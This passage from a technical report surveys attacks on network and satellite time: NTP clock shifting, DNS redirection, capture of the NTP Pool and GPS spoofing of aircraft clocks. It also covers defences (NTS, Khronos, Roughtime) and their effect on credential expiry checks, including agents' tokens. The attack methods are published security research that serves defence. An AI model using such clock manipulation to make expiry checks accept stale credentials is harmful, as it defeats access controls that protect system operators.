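Some of Selvi's targets updated their clocks at predictable intervals and accepted a new time at once. ntpd makes more checks, and Malhotra and colleagues examined whether attackers could get past them. The researchers began informing developers on 20 August 2015, published their results two months later, and presented them at a conference in February 2016.

An on-path attacker who stays within ntpd's 1,000-second limit has to move the clock in small steps and wait between them, so shifting it by one year would take at least 114 days. The attack is much quicker after a restart because of the start-up option that probably let ntpd accept the year 2000 in 2012. In the laboratory, two versions of ntpd accepted a jump of ten years in either direction after a restart. An attacker can wait for an ordinary restart, such as one after a software update.

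The study also found a flaw that let the attacker postpone the large jump until well after a restart, when a user might be less likely to notice a wrong date. Under some conditions, ntpd went on accepting errors of any size after its first correction. The attacker could then make the clock wrong for a few minutes and put it right again. In an attack on an expiry check, the verifier would accept an expired credential during that time, and anyone who examined the clock later would find it correct.

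Malhotra and colleagues advised operators either to start ntpd without the option that permits large clock jumps or to watch for suspicious restarts. They asked developers to make ntpd stop allowing such jumps after the first correction.

**Stopping a client from synchronising.** An NTP server that receives too many requests can send a client a message to stop querying it for a while. ntpd acted on such messages without checking the timestamp that serves as a nonce, so an off-path attacker could forge them. In tests, one forged message kept a client from contacting its server for at least 36 hours, and the researchers expected that another could do so for about a year. An attacker could repeat this for each of the client's servers. A scan found more than 13 million addresses that answered the kind of query the attack relied on, but it didn't establish how many would have acted on the forged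 message.

This attack leaves the client's clock to drift rather than giving it a false time. On most machines the drift does little harm. At 1.3 seconds a day, a clock would need about 230 days to exceed the Kerberos tolerance. Malhotra and colleagues warned that clocks on virtual machines and heavily loaded computers may keep much worse time. Agents often run on virtual machines, so the attack could matter more for them.

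**Changing the time off-path.** The study's most difficult attack exploited how computers split long messages and reassemble them. On some systems, an attacker could insert false times into an otherwise genuine reply without seeing the client's request. The test client moved its clock back by ten minutes and then by a day.

The attack was a proof of concept, and the researchers made it easier to carry out. They couldn't find a suitable operating system for the client, so they wrote their own software to reassemble the messages. The client also sent the attacking machine a number that a real attacker would have had to work out. The client used only one time server, so it had no other replies to compare.

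To estimate the exposure, Malhotra and colleagues scanned about 13 million servers and found 11,802 that kept good time and met the server-side conditions. Fourteen of these were stratum 1 servers, and one stratum 2 server in South Korea had more than 19,000 clients. The attack also required the client to reassemble messages in an unusual way. Testing for this could crash many older systems, so they tested only 384 clients that they knew were safe to test, and five behaved as the attack required. They called the number of exposed machines "small but non-negligible". Their main remedy was for operating systems not to split messages into such small pieces, which was already the case in recent versions of Linux and Windows.

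The maintainers of ntpd, the Red Hat security team and Cisco quickly patched the flaw that let an outsider forge the message telling a client to stop asking a server for the time. An attacker could still provoke a real server into sending that message, though this took more effort, and the problem remained open when the final paper appeared in early 2016. Dark Reading's *Undermining Security By Attacking Computer Clocks* was therefore only partly right to describe the vulnerabilities as "now patched".

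A patch also protects only the servers where it is installed. Among servers that reported their ntpd version in May 2015, nearly two million ran the most common release, which dated from 2001, while about 36,000 ran the latest.

### Reaching NTP through the domain name system

Most clients find their time servers by looking up a name, such as pool.ntp.org, in the domain name system (DNS), which translates it into the servers' numerical addresses. A computer called a resolver looks up the answer for the client and stores it for a while. Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner (2020), in *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time*, showed that an attacker who gets a false answer into the resolver's store can send the client to time servers the attacker chooses.

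Jeitner and colleagues considered the DNS attack more practical than the Boston group's off-path attack. The off-path attack altered the replies from one server, and a client with several servers would usually ignore one that disagreed with the others. A false DNS answer can replace most or all of the client's servers with ones that agree with each other. Jeitner and colleagues stated that only 0.0008% of servers were exposed to the earlier attack. The Boston study's counts give about 0.09%, which is a hundred times higher but still small.

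A client is easiest to redirect when it starts, because it has no servers yet and must request some. All seven client programs that Jeitner and colleagues examined were vulnerable to the attack at start-up. Some programs can limit how far the clock jumps, but they often didn't apply the limit at that stage.

A running client already has time servers, so the attacker must first make it drop them. Four of the seven programs would then query DNS for replacements. By the study's estimate, these four accounted for at least 45% of the NTP Pool's clients. Jeitner and colleagues tested three of them in the laboratory with a server that was 500 seconds slow, and all three began adjusting their clocks to the false time. ntpd took 17 minutes if the attacker knew its servers in advance and 47 minutes if not. chrony took 57 minutes, and the third program took 84.

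An error of 500 seconds is within ntpd's limit but could more than double the life of a five-minute token. In these tests, however, the researchers reconfigured their own resolver to give the false answer, so the times don't include how long it would take to forge an answer on a real network.

The attack on a running client also depended on which servers the client used. The attacker could make the client drop a server only if that server stopped answering clients that appeared to query it too often, as about 38% of the 2,432 pool servers in the study did. ntpd typically had six servers and looked for new ones only after losing four. An ntpd client had an estimated 2.1% chance of being vulnerable if the attacker had to find its servers one at a time, and 15.3% if the attacker knew them all. For a client with a single server, the estimate was 38%.

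Jeitner and colleagues also measured how many parts of DNS were open to false answers:

- DNSSEC signatures would have prevented the attack, but none of the pool's 30 name servers supported them. Cloudflare was the only time service the researchers found with a signed name.
- Only about 19% to 29% of web users, depending on the region, had a resolver that checked signatures.
- Of the pool's name servers, 16 would split their answers into pieces, which the off-path forgery required.
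- In a test of 5,847 web users, 91% had a resolver that accepted answers in pieces. Among publicly accessible resolvers that served NTP clients, the figure was 32%.

The researchers couldn't reliably test whether the web users' resolvers behind the 91% figure also served NTP clients, and assumed that many did.

The recommended immediate remedy was to give clients a fixed list of numerical server addresses so that they wouldn't need DNS to find time servers. The attack also worked in principle against Chronos, a client designed to tolerate malicious time servers, because it relied on DNS for its list of servers.

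### Exposure in 2025 and 2026

The measurements from 2015 and 2020 are too old to show how many machines are vulnerable now, but recent research shows that the general conditions persist. Beverly and Rye (2026) write in *On Borrowed Time* that NTP is still the usual way to set clocks across the internet. They consider the NTP Pool an attractive target because volunteers run its servers and a great many devices depend on it, including parts of the internet's infrastructure.

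Less is known about the clients. Konjerla, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Are NTP clients always right?*, tested client programs in normal conditions and under attack because earlier research had concentrated on the protocol and its servers. Ordinary software bugs add to the risk. Nasrullah and Anwar found 98 recorded vulnerabilities in the NTP.org software, which both clients and servers use. A flaw in a server can affect more machines than a flaw in a client, because it can change the time on every machine that follows the server.

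### Attacks in use

None of these studies reports a confirmed case, outside a laboratory, of an attacker using NTP to shift a victim's clock. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An attacker who restores the correct time afterwards leaves little trace, and a victim who notices a wrong clock may attribute it to a fault like the one in 2012.

The best known of the other ways attackers abuse NTP is reflection, in which they send requests that appear to come from a victim so that time servers flood the victim with replies. Reflection can overwhelm a network but doesn't change anyone's clock. OffSeq's *NTP attacks & scanning (port 123)* counts 5,057 attacks from 1,387 addresses in 30 days on the company's decoy servers, and classes the activity as reflection.

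Some people join the NTP Pool to find machines to scan. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* describes an experiment that sent requests to 2,335 pool servers between February 2025 and April 2026, using a different return address each time. A later probe of one of those addresses showed which server had passed it on. The researchers traced 22 servers whose operators were collecting clients' addresses in order to scan the machines for open services and weaknesses. One operator was a cybersecurity insurance firm. The experiment was designed to detect only scanning, so it can't rule out that some pool servers also give selected clients the wrong time.

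The most serious public allegation concerns China's National Time Service Center, which generates the country's standard time. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre. Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025) reports the ministry's claim that the agency broke into employees' phones from March 2022 and used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers from April 2023. Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) adds that the ministry alleged an attempt to get into a key timing system in 2023 and 2024. The ministry said it had evidence but did not publish it with the accusation. It warned that damage to the centre could have disrupted communications, finance and power, but the reports do not mention false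 time reaching anyone. The alleged method also differed from the attacks that researchers had published. An attacker who controlled the source of a country's time would not need to forge NTP messages, so authenticating those messages would not stop the attack.

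## NTS, Khronos and Roughtime, three ways to secure network time

A client can get the wrong time because someone forged or delayed a reply, or because the server itself was wrong. Three newer protocols each deal with part of this problem. Network Time Security (NTS) lets a client check that a reply came from the server it asked. Khronos compares the client's clock with so many servers that a dishonest minority has little effect. Roughtime servers sign the times they give out, so a client that gets contradictory times from two servers can prove the contradiction to others.

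### Network Time Security

Installing secret keys by hand didn't work for public servers, and remembering a separate key for each of millions of clients would also burden them. Franke, Sibold and colleagues (2020), in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, published a standard that avoids both problems. The client gets its keys over TLS and then stores them on the server's behalf:

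1. The client opens a TLS connection to a key server and checks its certificate, as a browser does with a website.
2. The client and the key server each derive the same two secret keys from the connection, one for requests and one for replies.
3. The key server sends the client the address of a time server and a supply of cookies. A cookie typically contains the client's keys, encrypted so that only the operator's servers can read them. The connection then closes, and the key server keeps no record of the client.
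4. The client sends the time server an ordinary NTP request with three additions: a cookie, a random number at least 32 bytes long, and an authentication code computed with the request key.
5. The time server decrypts the cookie, recovers the keys and checks the code. Its reply contains the usual timestamps, the same random number, a new cookie, and a code computed with the reply key.
6. The client accepts the reply only if the random number matches a request that it has just sent and the code is correct.

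The random number serves as a nonce. The client uses a different cookie each time so that an observer can't track a laptop as it moves between networks. The timestamps travel unencrypted because the time isn't secret, but changing them invalidates the authentication code.

NTS would stop most of the attacks in the previous section. An off-path attacker can't compute the authentication code, and inserting false times into a genuine reply invalidates it. A false DNS answer would lead the client to a machine that doesn't have the right certificate.

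An on-path attacker who can see the random number can still forge a server's rejection message, because that message has no authentication code. The client may then repeat the key exchange, which the attacker can block. A badly designed client might then fail open by falling back to ordinary NTP, which lets the attacker forge replies again. Franke and colleagues therefore advise against this fallback unless the user explicitly chooses it. Following the advice may leave a client without a time source, but a drifting clock is much less dangerous than one that an attacker sets.

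NTS authenticates the server but doesn't verify that the time it sends is correct. If the Navy's servers had used NTS in 2012, they would still have sent the year 2000, with a valid authentication code. Anyone who steals the key that protects the cookies can also pose as the server. A time server gets its own time from another source, over a link that the client knows nothing about. *Must NTS be proven end to end?* (2026), by RDEM Systems, a company that runs NTS servers, reports that its measurements could not establish how secure that link was.

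### How far delayed messages can move a clock

NTS also can't stop an on-path attacker from delaying messages, because a delayed message still passes authentication. But the resulting error in NTP's offset is at most half the measured round-trip delay, because it equals half the difference between the travel times in each direction.

Suppose the client's clock is exactly right, each message normally takes 40 milliseconds, and the server needs 10 milliseconds to answer. The client sends its request at 12:00:00.000. The server receives it at 12:00:00.040 and replies at 12:00:00.050. An attacker holds the reply for 900 milliseconds, so it arrives at 12:00:00.990. The client computes an offset of (0.040 − 0.940) / 2 = −0.450 seconds and a delay of 0.980 seconds. The negative offset makes its clock appear fast, so the client moves it back 450 milliseconds. If the attacker had held the request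 instead, the client would have moved its clock forward 450 milliseconds.

To cause a larger error, an attacker must hold the message longer, which the client sees as a longer delay. According to Franke and colleagues, NTP by default rejects a server if the total delay, including the server's own path to its reference clock, exceeds one second. This limits the error to half a second, although some programs allow longer delays.

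Repeating the attack doesn't increase the error. Once the clock is 450 milliseconds slow, the true offset is +450 milliseconds. Delaying another reply by 900 milliseconds subtracts 450 milliseconds from the measured offset, so the client measures zero and doesn't adjust its clock.

In *Preventing (Network) Time Travel with Chronos*, Deutsch, Rozen Schiff and colleagues (2018) gave delay attacks as one reason why authentication alone can't secure NTP. They were concerned with errors as small as 100 milliseconds, so half a second was a serious failure. An error of that size matters much less for most controls on agents. The five-minute tolerance in Kerberos is 600 times as long.

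### How many servers offer NTS

Six years after the standard appeared, most public time servers still don't offer NTS. RDEM Systems' *Time servers in Europe* (2026) reports tests from six networks and counts 217 machines with NTS in Europe on 25 October 2026. They were in 22 of the 40 countries covered. RDEM Systems' *World map of NTP and NTS* gives figures for other regions:

| Region | Machines counted | Machines with NTS | Share |
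|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3,162 | 217 | 6.9% |
| North America | 1,275 | 37 | 2.9% |
| Asia | 646 | 17 | 2.6% |
| Eurasia | 398 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Oceania | 218 | 12 | 5.5% |
| South America | 97 | 20 | 20.6% |
| Africa | 90 | 2 | 2.2% |

In August 2026, RDEM Systems found ten machines that advertised NTS and completed the key exchange but did not provide the security. RDEM runs about 8% of the European machines with NTS, so it has a stake in the subject.

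The number of servers is a poor guide to the number of clients, because a few large companies serve a great many devices. *BigTime* (2026), a study of large time providers, found that only Cloudflare among them offered NTS. Microsoft's servers still used version 3 of NTP, whereas NTS works with version 4, so a Windows computer that gets its time from those servers cannot use NTS with them. The providers' time was generally accurate. The largest error the study highlights was up to 50 milliseconds on three Microsoft servers, and it lasted several hours.

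### Khronos

NTS gives little protection if an attacker controls the server. Khronos was designed for that case, and it requires no change to the servers. Deutsch and colleagues first published the method as Chronos, a replacement for the part of an NTP client that chooses between servers. Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, describe the later version, which runs alongside an ordinary NTP client. The ordinary client sets the clock, and Khronos takes over only if it detects a problem. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

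1. Khronos uses DNS to collect the addresses of up to 500 time servers, and repeats this every two weeks.
2. At each check, it picks 15 of them at random and asks them for the time. It makes one check for every ten ordinary NTP updates.
3. It sorts the 15 offsets and discards the five lowest and the five highest.
4. It tests whether the remaining five lie within 50 milliseconds of each other, and whether their average is close to what the client's clock would predict.
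5. If both tests succeed, it uses the average as its estimate of the clock's error. If the error is more than 30 milliseconds, Khronos corrects the clock and should notify the user.
6. If either test fails, it picks another 15 servers. After three failures it enters "panic mode", in which it asks every server on the list, discards the lowest and highest thirds of the answers, and averages the rest.

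An attacker who controls most of the servers in a sample can mislead an ordinary NTP client, but Khronos can withstand one who controls nine of the 15. The other six servers give roughly the right time, which is enough to keep the average of the five remaining answers about right. If any of the six servers' answers remains, the first test ensures that the other four are close to it. If none remains, some were discarded among the five lowest and others among the five highest, since neither group can hold all six. The remaining answers therefore lie between correct ones.

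The attacker therefore needs at least ten of the 15. Deutsch and colleagues expressed the protection as the time an attacker would have to wait for this to happen. Suppose the attacker controls one-seventh of a list of 500 servers and the client makes one check an hour. Moving the clock by 100 milliseconds would then take at least 22 years on average. The chance of drawing ten or more of the attacker's servers in a single sample is approximately

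P = Σ C(15, k) × (1/7)^k × (6/7)^(15 − k), for k = 10 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k servers from 15. This comes to about 0.0000053, or once in 188,000 hourly checks, which is between 21 and 22 years.

One such draw can't move the clock by more than about 100 milliseconds, because the second test would reject a larger change. Moving it by 200 milliseconds takes two such draws in a row, which would happen about once in four million years. If the assumptions hold, an error of several minutes is practically impossible.

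The result depends heavily on the attacker's share of the servers. If the attacker controls one-third of the list instead of one-seventh, the same calculation gives a successful draw about every five days. Panic mode is also reliable only if the attacker controls less than a third of the list, because it averages the middle third of the answers without checking that they agree.

Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that no way of choosing between servers can help if the attacker controls most of them or controls the client's only connection, for example through a compromised home router. The second case is less hopeless than they suggest if the servers also use NTS, because the router could then block or delay replies but not forge them.

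### Dishonest servers in the public pool

In *A Devil of a Time*, Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira (2021) studied how easily an attacker could gain a large share of the NTP Pool. Two of them had also worked on Chronos, and the paper's results cast doubt on Chronos's main assumption.

They first considered an attacker who takes over existing servers. Most servers in the pool get their time from other time servers, so an error at an influential one spreads to many others. The pool then had about 2,800 servers in Europe and 900 in North America. An attacker who controlled a few dozen of the most influential servers could shift the clocks of many clients across Europe or the United States by hours. The pool's monitor removes a server with the wrong time within about 12 minutes, but many clients keep using it for tens of minutes or even hours.

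An attacker could do more damage with less effort by adding new servers. The pool lets volunteers request up to 1,000 times the default share of clients for a server. Perry and colleagues estimated that an attacker with tens of new servers could control most of those assigned to a client in Canada or the United Kingdom. This attack could shift clocks by days, weeks or months. To test the attack, the researchers added their own servers to the real pool, but gave false times only to their own clients.

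Both attacks also threaten Chronos, which collected its list of servers from the pool. An attacker with enough servers in the pool would have a large share of the list. If many servers on the list get their time from the same few sources, an attacker who controls those sources can influence far more than one-seventh of the answers. Collecting the list through DNS is another weakness, as the DNS attack in the previous section showed.

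Perry and colleagues proposed that Chronos should use a separate list of stratum 1 servers, so that an error at one couldn't spread to the others. Somebody would check each server before adding it, for example by confirming that a reputable organisation owned it. Chronos would run in the background, as Khronos now does, and contact these servers less often than an ordinary client. This would also avoid overloading the smallest servers in the pool, which would have received 200 to 300 times their usual traffic under the original design if every client had chosen servers at random.

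Rozen-Schiff and colleagues adopted the background design in 2024, but not the requirement for a checked list. Their document still recommends collecting servers from public pools, although users may choose them by hand. The guarantee of more than 20 years therefore depends on an assumption about the pool that the protocol doesn't enforce.

More recent measurements suggest that the pool is still vulnerable. Beverly and Rye collected data on more than 15,000 active and inactive servers over nine months, ending in July 2025. They calculated that an attacker with ten or fewer servers could capture most of the pool's traffic in 90% of countries. This is a greater danger to ordinary clients than to Khronos, since ten servers would make up only 2% of a list of 500. A greater danger to Khronos is that only 19.7% of the pool's active servers were fully independent. The others shared an owner, a network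 or even a single machine. Taking over one operator with 72 servers on the list would be enough to control one-seventh of it.

No figures seem to be public on how many computers run Khronos. The 2024 document is informational and not an internet standard. Rozen-Schiff and colleagues say that Khronos isn't suitable for data centres and companies that get their time from a local atomic clock, a GPS receiver or a dedicated server. That probably excludes many of the machines that agents run on.

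### Roughtime

A client that uses NTS can't prove to anyone else that a server gave it the wrong time, because it shares the reply key with the server and could have written the false reply itself. Khronos doesn't provide proof either. Roughtime does, by using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the server can make.

The protocol is connected to the research in the previous section because Malhotra and Langley wrote early drafts of it. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes the current version. The client sends a request containing a random 32-byte nonce, and the server returns a time, an error radius in whole seconds, and a signature. By signing, the server guarantees that the true time was within the radius when it handled the request. If the server returns 12:00:00 with a radius of three seconds, the true time should be between 11:59:57 and 12:00:03.

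The signature also covers a value computed from the client's request, which contains a nonce. The server can't know the nonce in advance, so it must have signed the reply after the client sent the request. The client limits how long it will wait for the reply, which restricts the effect of delayed messages.

Signing takes much more work than answering an ordinary NTP request, so a Roughtime server can use one signature for many clients. It does this with a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes, short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes.

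Suppose four requests arrive together. The server computes a hash of each request, h1 to h4. It combines h1 and h2 into a new hash, h12, and h3 and h4 into h34. It then combines h12 and h34 into a single hash called the root, and signs the root together with the time and the radius.

The first client receives the signed root along with h2 and h34. It computes h1 from its own request, combines it with h2 to get h12, and combines that with h34. If the result matches the signed root, the server must have included the client's request in the batch. A batch of 1,024 requests needs only one signature, and each client receives ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes.

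Ladd and Dansarie also designed parts of Roughtime in response to problems with NTP. Roughtime has no error messages, because attackers can forge NTP's error messages to make a client stop using a server. Servers should also deliberately send a few replies with a wrong time and an invalid signature. A client that doesn't check signatures will then occasionally get the wrong time, which should expose the fault.

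### Proving that a server was wrong

A client can catch a false time by linking its requests to different servers. It asks server A first, then creates the nonce for server B by hashing A's whole reply with a new random number. B's reply must therefore be later than A's, and anyone who has the messages can verify the order.

Suppose A is correct and B is ten minutes slow. The client asks B one second after A, and both servers state a radius of three seconds:

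| Reply | Stated time | Earliest possible time | Latest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from A | 12:00:00 | 11:59:57 | 12:00:03 |
| Second, from B | 11:50:01 | 11:49:58 | 11:50:04 |

If A is right, it was at least 11:59:57 when A replied. B replied afterwards, but according to B it was 11:50:04 at the latest. Both can't be true. In general, two replies are consistent only if

earlier reply's time − its radius ≤ later reply's time + its radius

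The order of the requests matters. If the client had asked B first, it would have received 11:50:00 from B and then 12:00:01 from A, which is consistent with a ten-minute wait between the requests. Ladd and Dansarie therefore require the client to query its servers twice in the same order. In the sequence B, A, B, A, the second reply from B comes after a reply from A and reveals the error.

The client can then send a report containing the requests, the replies and the random numbers. Anyone who knows the servers' public keys can check the report, and the client can't have invented the replies because it can't produce the servers' signatures.

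The report proves that at least one server was wrong, but not which one. The protocol requires at least three servers run by different organisations. If a third server agrees with A, B is probably at fault, but A and the third server could share an error, as the Navy's two servers did. Small errors can also escape detection, because two servers with a radius of three seconds each can differ by about six seconds without contradicting each other.

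A report has no effect unless somebody acts on it, but Ladd and Dansarie leave open who should maintain the list of trusted servers, who should judge the reports, and when to remove a server. They call these procedures essential for security and suggest that an online forum where people review the evidence might be a simple solution. They also warn that Roughtime's signatures won't withstand quantum computers, so the protocol will need a new version before those arrive.

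Roughtime is still experimental. By 30 March 2026, Ladd and Dansarie's 19th draft had reached the RFC Editor, which prepares internet standards and related documents for publication. The final version doesn't appear to have come out since. Dansarie announced an earlier draft in *New Roughtime IETF draft*, which mentions a running server and software for servers and clients. There seem to be no published figures on how many clients use Roughtime.

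### The starting problem

NTS relies on a certificate that is valid only between two dates. A computer that doesn't know the date can't tell whether the certificate has expired, but it needs the certificate to get the date securely. This problem can affect a new device, or one without a battery to keep its clock running while switched off.

The computer could ignore the dates on the certificate, but then an attacker who had stolen the key to an expired certificate could pose as the time server. Franke and colleagues say that there is no perfect solution and suggest several precautions:

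- The client should check whether trusted software has already set the clock. If so, it can apply the dates strictly.
- An administrator should be able to require strict checking at all times. This makes sense on a machine with a battery-backed clock.
- The client should regularly save the time to disk, and refuse any certificate that expired before the last saved time.
- The client should check that the time it receives falls within the certificate's dates.
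- The client should use several servers, so that one stolen key isn't enough.

These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Suppose a machine last saved the time in January 2026 and starts up again in December. An attacker has the key to a certificate that was valid from March to May. The certificate expired after the last saved time, so the machine may accept it. The attacker must supply a date between March and May, which would leave the clock at least six months slow. The machine would then treat an access token that expired in June as valid. Using several servers would prevent this if the attacker had keys for only a minority of them.

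Roughtime doesn't have this problem, because a server's long-term key has no expiry date. The server uses it to sign a temporary key, then signs its replies with the temporary key. The temporary key has a start and end date, but the client checks them against the time in the reply, not its own clock. A client therefore needs only a list of servers and their long-term keys, which can come with its operating system. A device that has been off for years can still get the time if enough of those servers use the same keys.

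A computer can use Roughtime to get the time to within a few seconds, use that to check the NTS certificate, and then get a more accurate time through NTS.

A client can also use the Roughtime reading to limit later clock changes. With a radius of three seconds and a drift of 15 parts per million, the clock should still be within about 4.3 seconds of the true time a day later, plus a small allowance for network delay. Ladd and Dansarie suggest that a client could reject any NTP measurement outside this range. The client would refuse a time that was ten minutes slow, even from a server with a valid certificate, whereas ntpd would accept it because its limit is 1,000 seconds. A clock error of four seconds would add a negligible amount to the life of a five-minute token.

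## GPS spoofing that changed clocks

NTS and similar protocols protect time as it crosses a network, but many of the servers at the top of the timing hierarchy get their own time by radio from satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Since late 2023, transmitters near conflict zones, mostly military ones, have done both to thousands of passing airliners. The interference has mainly disrupted navigation, but on some aircraft the false signals also shifted the clocks by hours or even years.

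### How a satellite receiver computes the time

GPS, run by the United States, is the most widely used of four worldwide satellite navigation systems. The others are the European Union's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. All four work in much the same way. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time it sent its signal, along with data about its orbit. The receiver works out its distance from the satellite by timing the signal's journey, which takes about 67 milliseconds from a GPS satellite directly overhead.

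The receiver times the journey with a cheap quartz clock. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the clock is one millisecond fast, every satellite seems 300 kilometres further away than it is:

measured distance = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the amount of time by which the receiver's clock is ahead. The true distance depends on the receiver's position, which has three unknown coordinates, and b is a fourth unknown. The receiver therefore needs at least four satellites to solve for its position and clock error together.

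False signals can change the time or position that a receiver calculates. If they all arrive one millisecond late, every measured distance grows by 300 kilometres. The receiver's calculation treats this shared increase as a clock error, so the position stays the same but the time becomes one millisecond slow. If the false signals change the distances by different amounts, the calculated position changes as well.

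Larger clock errors come from false data in the signal. The timing of the signals doesn't give the date, so each satellite also transmits a week number and the time since the week began. A false signal with the wrong week number can move a clock by years.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones that the receiver accepts as real. According to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from an association of air traffic control providers, aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew. They don't automatically detect spoofing, and its effects can continue after the aircraft has left the affected area.

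A clock that loses its GPS signal would typically drift by less than half a second over an eight-hour flight. Spoofing can suddenly make the clock wrong by any amount, and the receiver may still report normal operation.

### The airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years

Ken Munro, founder of the British security company Pen Test Partners, spoke about the effect of spoofing on clocks at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. He told Reuters about a recent incident in which the clocks on an aircraft belonging to a major Western airline suddenly jumped forward by years (Pearson, 2024, *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say*). The aircraft lost access to its encrypted communications and was grounded for weeks while engineers reset its systems by hand. Munro would not name the airline or the aircraft.

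Many aircraft systems check whether a digital certificate has expired by comparing its dates with a clock that follows GPS. If the clock jumps to 2030, the software treats a certificate valid until 2026 as expired, and the aircraft can no longer set up a secure link. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the certificate or the encryption keys and the ground station has the right time.

Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) adds that the passenger Wi-Fi was one of the first systems to fail, and some cabin crew services failed with it. Aircraft use certificates to check that new software came from the manufacturer, so a wrong date can interfere with maintenance too.

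The published accounts differ. The abstract of Munro's talk, as listed by TheTVDB (2024), states that all electronic communications failed, but Pen Test Partners notes that pilots always have voice radio as a backup. The abstract says the aircraft was out of service for several weeks, while the later article says two. The article also describes the certificates as not yet valid, which would happen if the clock had gone back, whereas a forward jump makes certificates look expired.

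All of these accounts come from Munro or his company, and outsiders can't check them without the airline's name. But there is independent evidence that such a case is possible. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others, found that spoofing had set aircraft clocks to dates in the past and well into the future. It also found that some receivers had to go back to the manufacturer for a full reset, and that repairs could take days or weeks.

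The repair took so long partly because of a safety feature. According to Pen Test Partners, many GPS receivers allow their clocks to be set forward but not back, since time should never run backwards. Once a false signal sets such a receiver's clock ahead, the receiver rejects the correct time because it is earlier.

Other protections against old dates have the same weakness. For example, if an NTS client saved a false date in 2034 as its last known time, it would refuse every certificate that expires before 2034, even after somebody had corrected its clock. A safe design needs an authenticated way to move the saved time back.

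### False times in messages to air traffic control

Most reported clock errors on aircraft have been smaller than the one Munro described. AIN's *GNSS jamming and spoofing events present growing danger* (2024) reports errors ranging from a couple of hours to 12 hours. Errors of that size rarely make a certificate expire, but they affect timestamped messages.

Pilots and controllers often exchange clearances and requests as text instead of by voice. The aircraft takes the timestamps for these messages from its own clock. OPSGROUP compared two versions of the system, and they treat a wrong time very differently:

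- The Aeronautical Telecommunication Network (ATN) compares the time on a message with the time on the ground. It can reject messages that seem too old or seem to come from the future, and the ground system may end the connection. CANSO adds that the aircraft may log on again, only for the ground system to disconnect it when the next wrong timestamp arrives.
- The Future Air Navigation System (FANS) doesn't compare the two clocks. If controllers have set a limit on message delay, a wrong aircraft clock can make a new message look late, and the crew sees a warning. They can still answer it and continue as normal.

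ATN fails closed, which protects better against replay but lets a false GPS signal cut off the text link. FANS keeps working but leaves the crew to decide whether a message is really late. Pen Test Partners wrote that a difference of more than one second would break the connection, which doesn't match OPSGROUP's description of FANS.

Losing the text link isn't dangerous by itself, because the crew can return to voice, but it increases the controllers' workload and the risk of misunderstanding. Ground systems may also discard an aircraft's automatic position reports if they carry the wrong time. Controllers then have to keep the aircraft further from others, which can force it to fly lower and burn more fuel. Munro did not expect spoofing to cause a crash, but worried that several minor problems could add up to a serious one.

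### How often spoofing changes the time

Airlines reported 193% more spoofing and 67% more jamming in 2025 than in 2023, according to the International Air Transport Association's 2025 safety report, published in March 2026 (IATA, 2026). CANSO wrote in April 2026 that thousands of interference events were happening every day. Neither figure shows how many clocks were affected.

OPSGROUP found that spoofing affected about 41,000 flights in one month in the summer of 2024, but its counts for that year have the same limitation. Its regional figures, such as 5,655 flights around Cyprus, rely on the positions aircraft broadcast, so they don't show whether the clocks changed too. Some well-known cases seem to have involved only position. Finnair, for example, paused flights to Tartu in Estonia in 2024 because aircraft couldn't rely on GPS for the approach.

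The best figures on time come from Boeing. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring program that runs in the aircraft's maintenance system and records each symptom of interference and where it occurred. Boeing engineer Murphy's presentation *GNSS RFI* (2026) gives results from 886 aircraft of 37 operators between June 2024 and May 2025. The aircraft made 305,510 flights and recorded GPS problems on 90,532 of them, or about 30%.

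| Symptom | Share of affected flights | Recovered before landing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of GPS | 72% | 94% |
| Wrong position or altitude | 19% | 88% |
| Wrong date or time | 9% | 77% |

About 8,100 flights, or 2.7% of the total, therefore had wrong dates or times. The error was still there at landing on nearly 1,900 of them. These totals don't separate small errors from large ones, so they don't show how many flights had an error big enough to affect a certificate or a message. Recovery rates ranged from 45% to 93% across receiver types, although Murphy warns that the types had encountered different kinds of interference.

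Time errors were the rarest symptom but the most persistent. One reason may be that some receivers do not accept a time earlier than the one they already have. Another may be that aircraft check time less carefully than position. Some navigation systems compare the GPS position with other sensors, but according to Murphy, many functions use the system's date and time without checking them. Murphy adds that the industry has not thought enough about how accurate and reliable shared time needs to be.

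### A false timestamp can outlast the false signal

A receiver may seem to recover from spoofing and then fail hours later. OPSGROUP explains how a false time can cause this. The receiver stores orbital data for each satellite, with a timestamp that determines when the data is too old to use. If a spoofer imitates satellites 13 to 20 and sends a time several hours ahead, the receiver stores false orbital data for those satellites with a timestamp in the future.

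When the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver picks up the real signals of satellites 1 to 10, and its position and time are correct again. Over the next few hours, some of those satellites set and the real satellites 14 to 20 rise. The receiver's stored data for satellites 14 to 20 is false but appears unexpired, so it ignores the new data they send. Its position becomes less and less accurate, although its time remains correct.

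This is an expiry check that fails open because the expiry date is false. The clock is already right, so correcting it doesn't help. Fully restarting the receiver erases the stored data and fixes the problem, but most receivers don't do this by themselves. OPSGROUP thought the scenario could explain the erratic track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which had been spoofed early on. An agent's credential has the same problem if the issuer's clock was fast when the issuer set the expiry date.

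### Satellite time errors without an attacker

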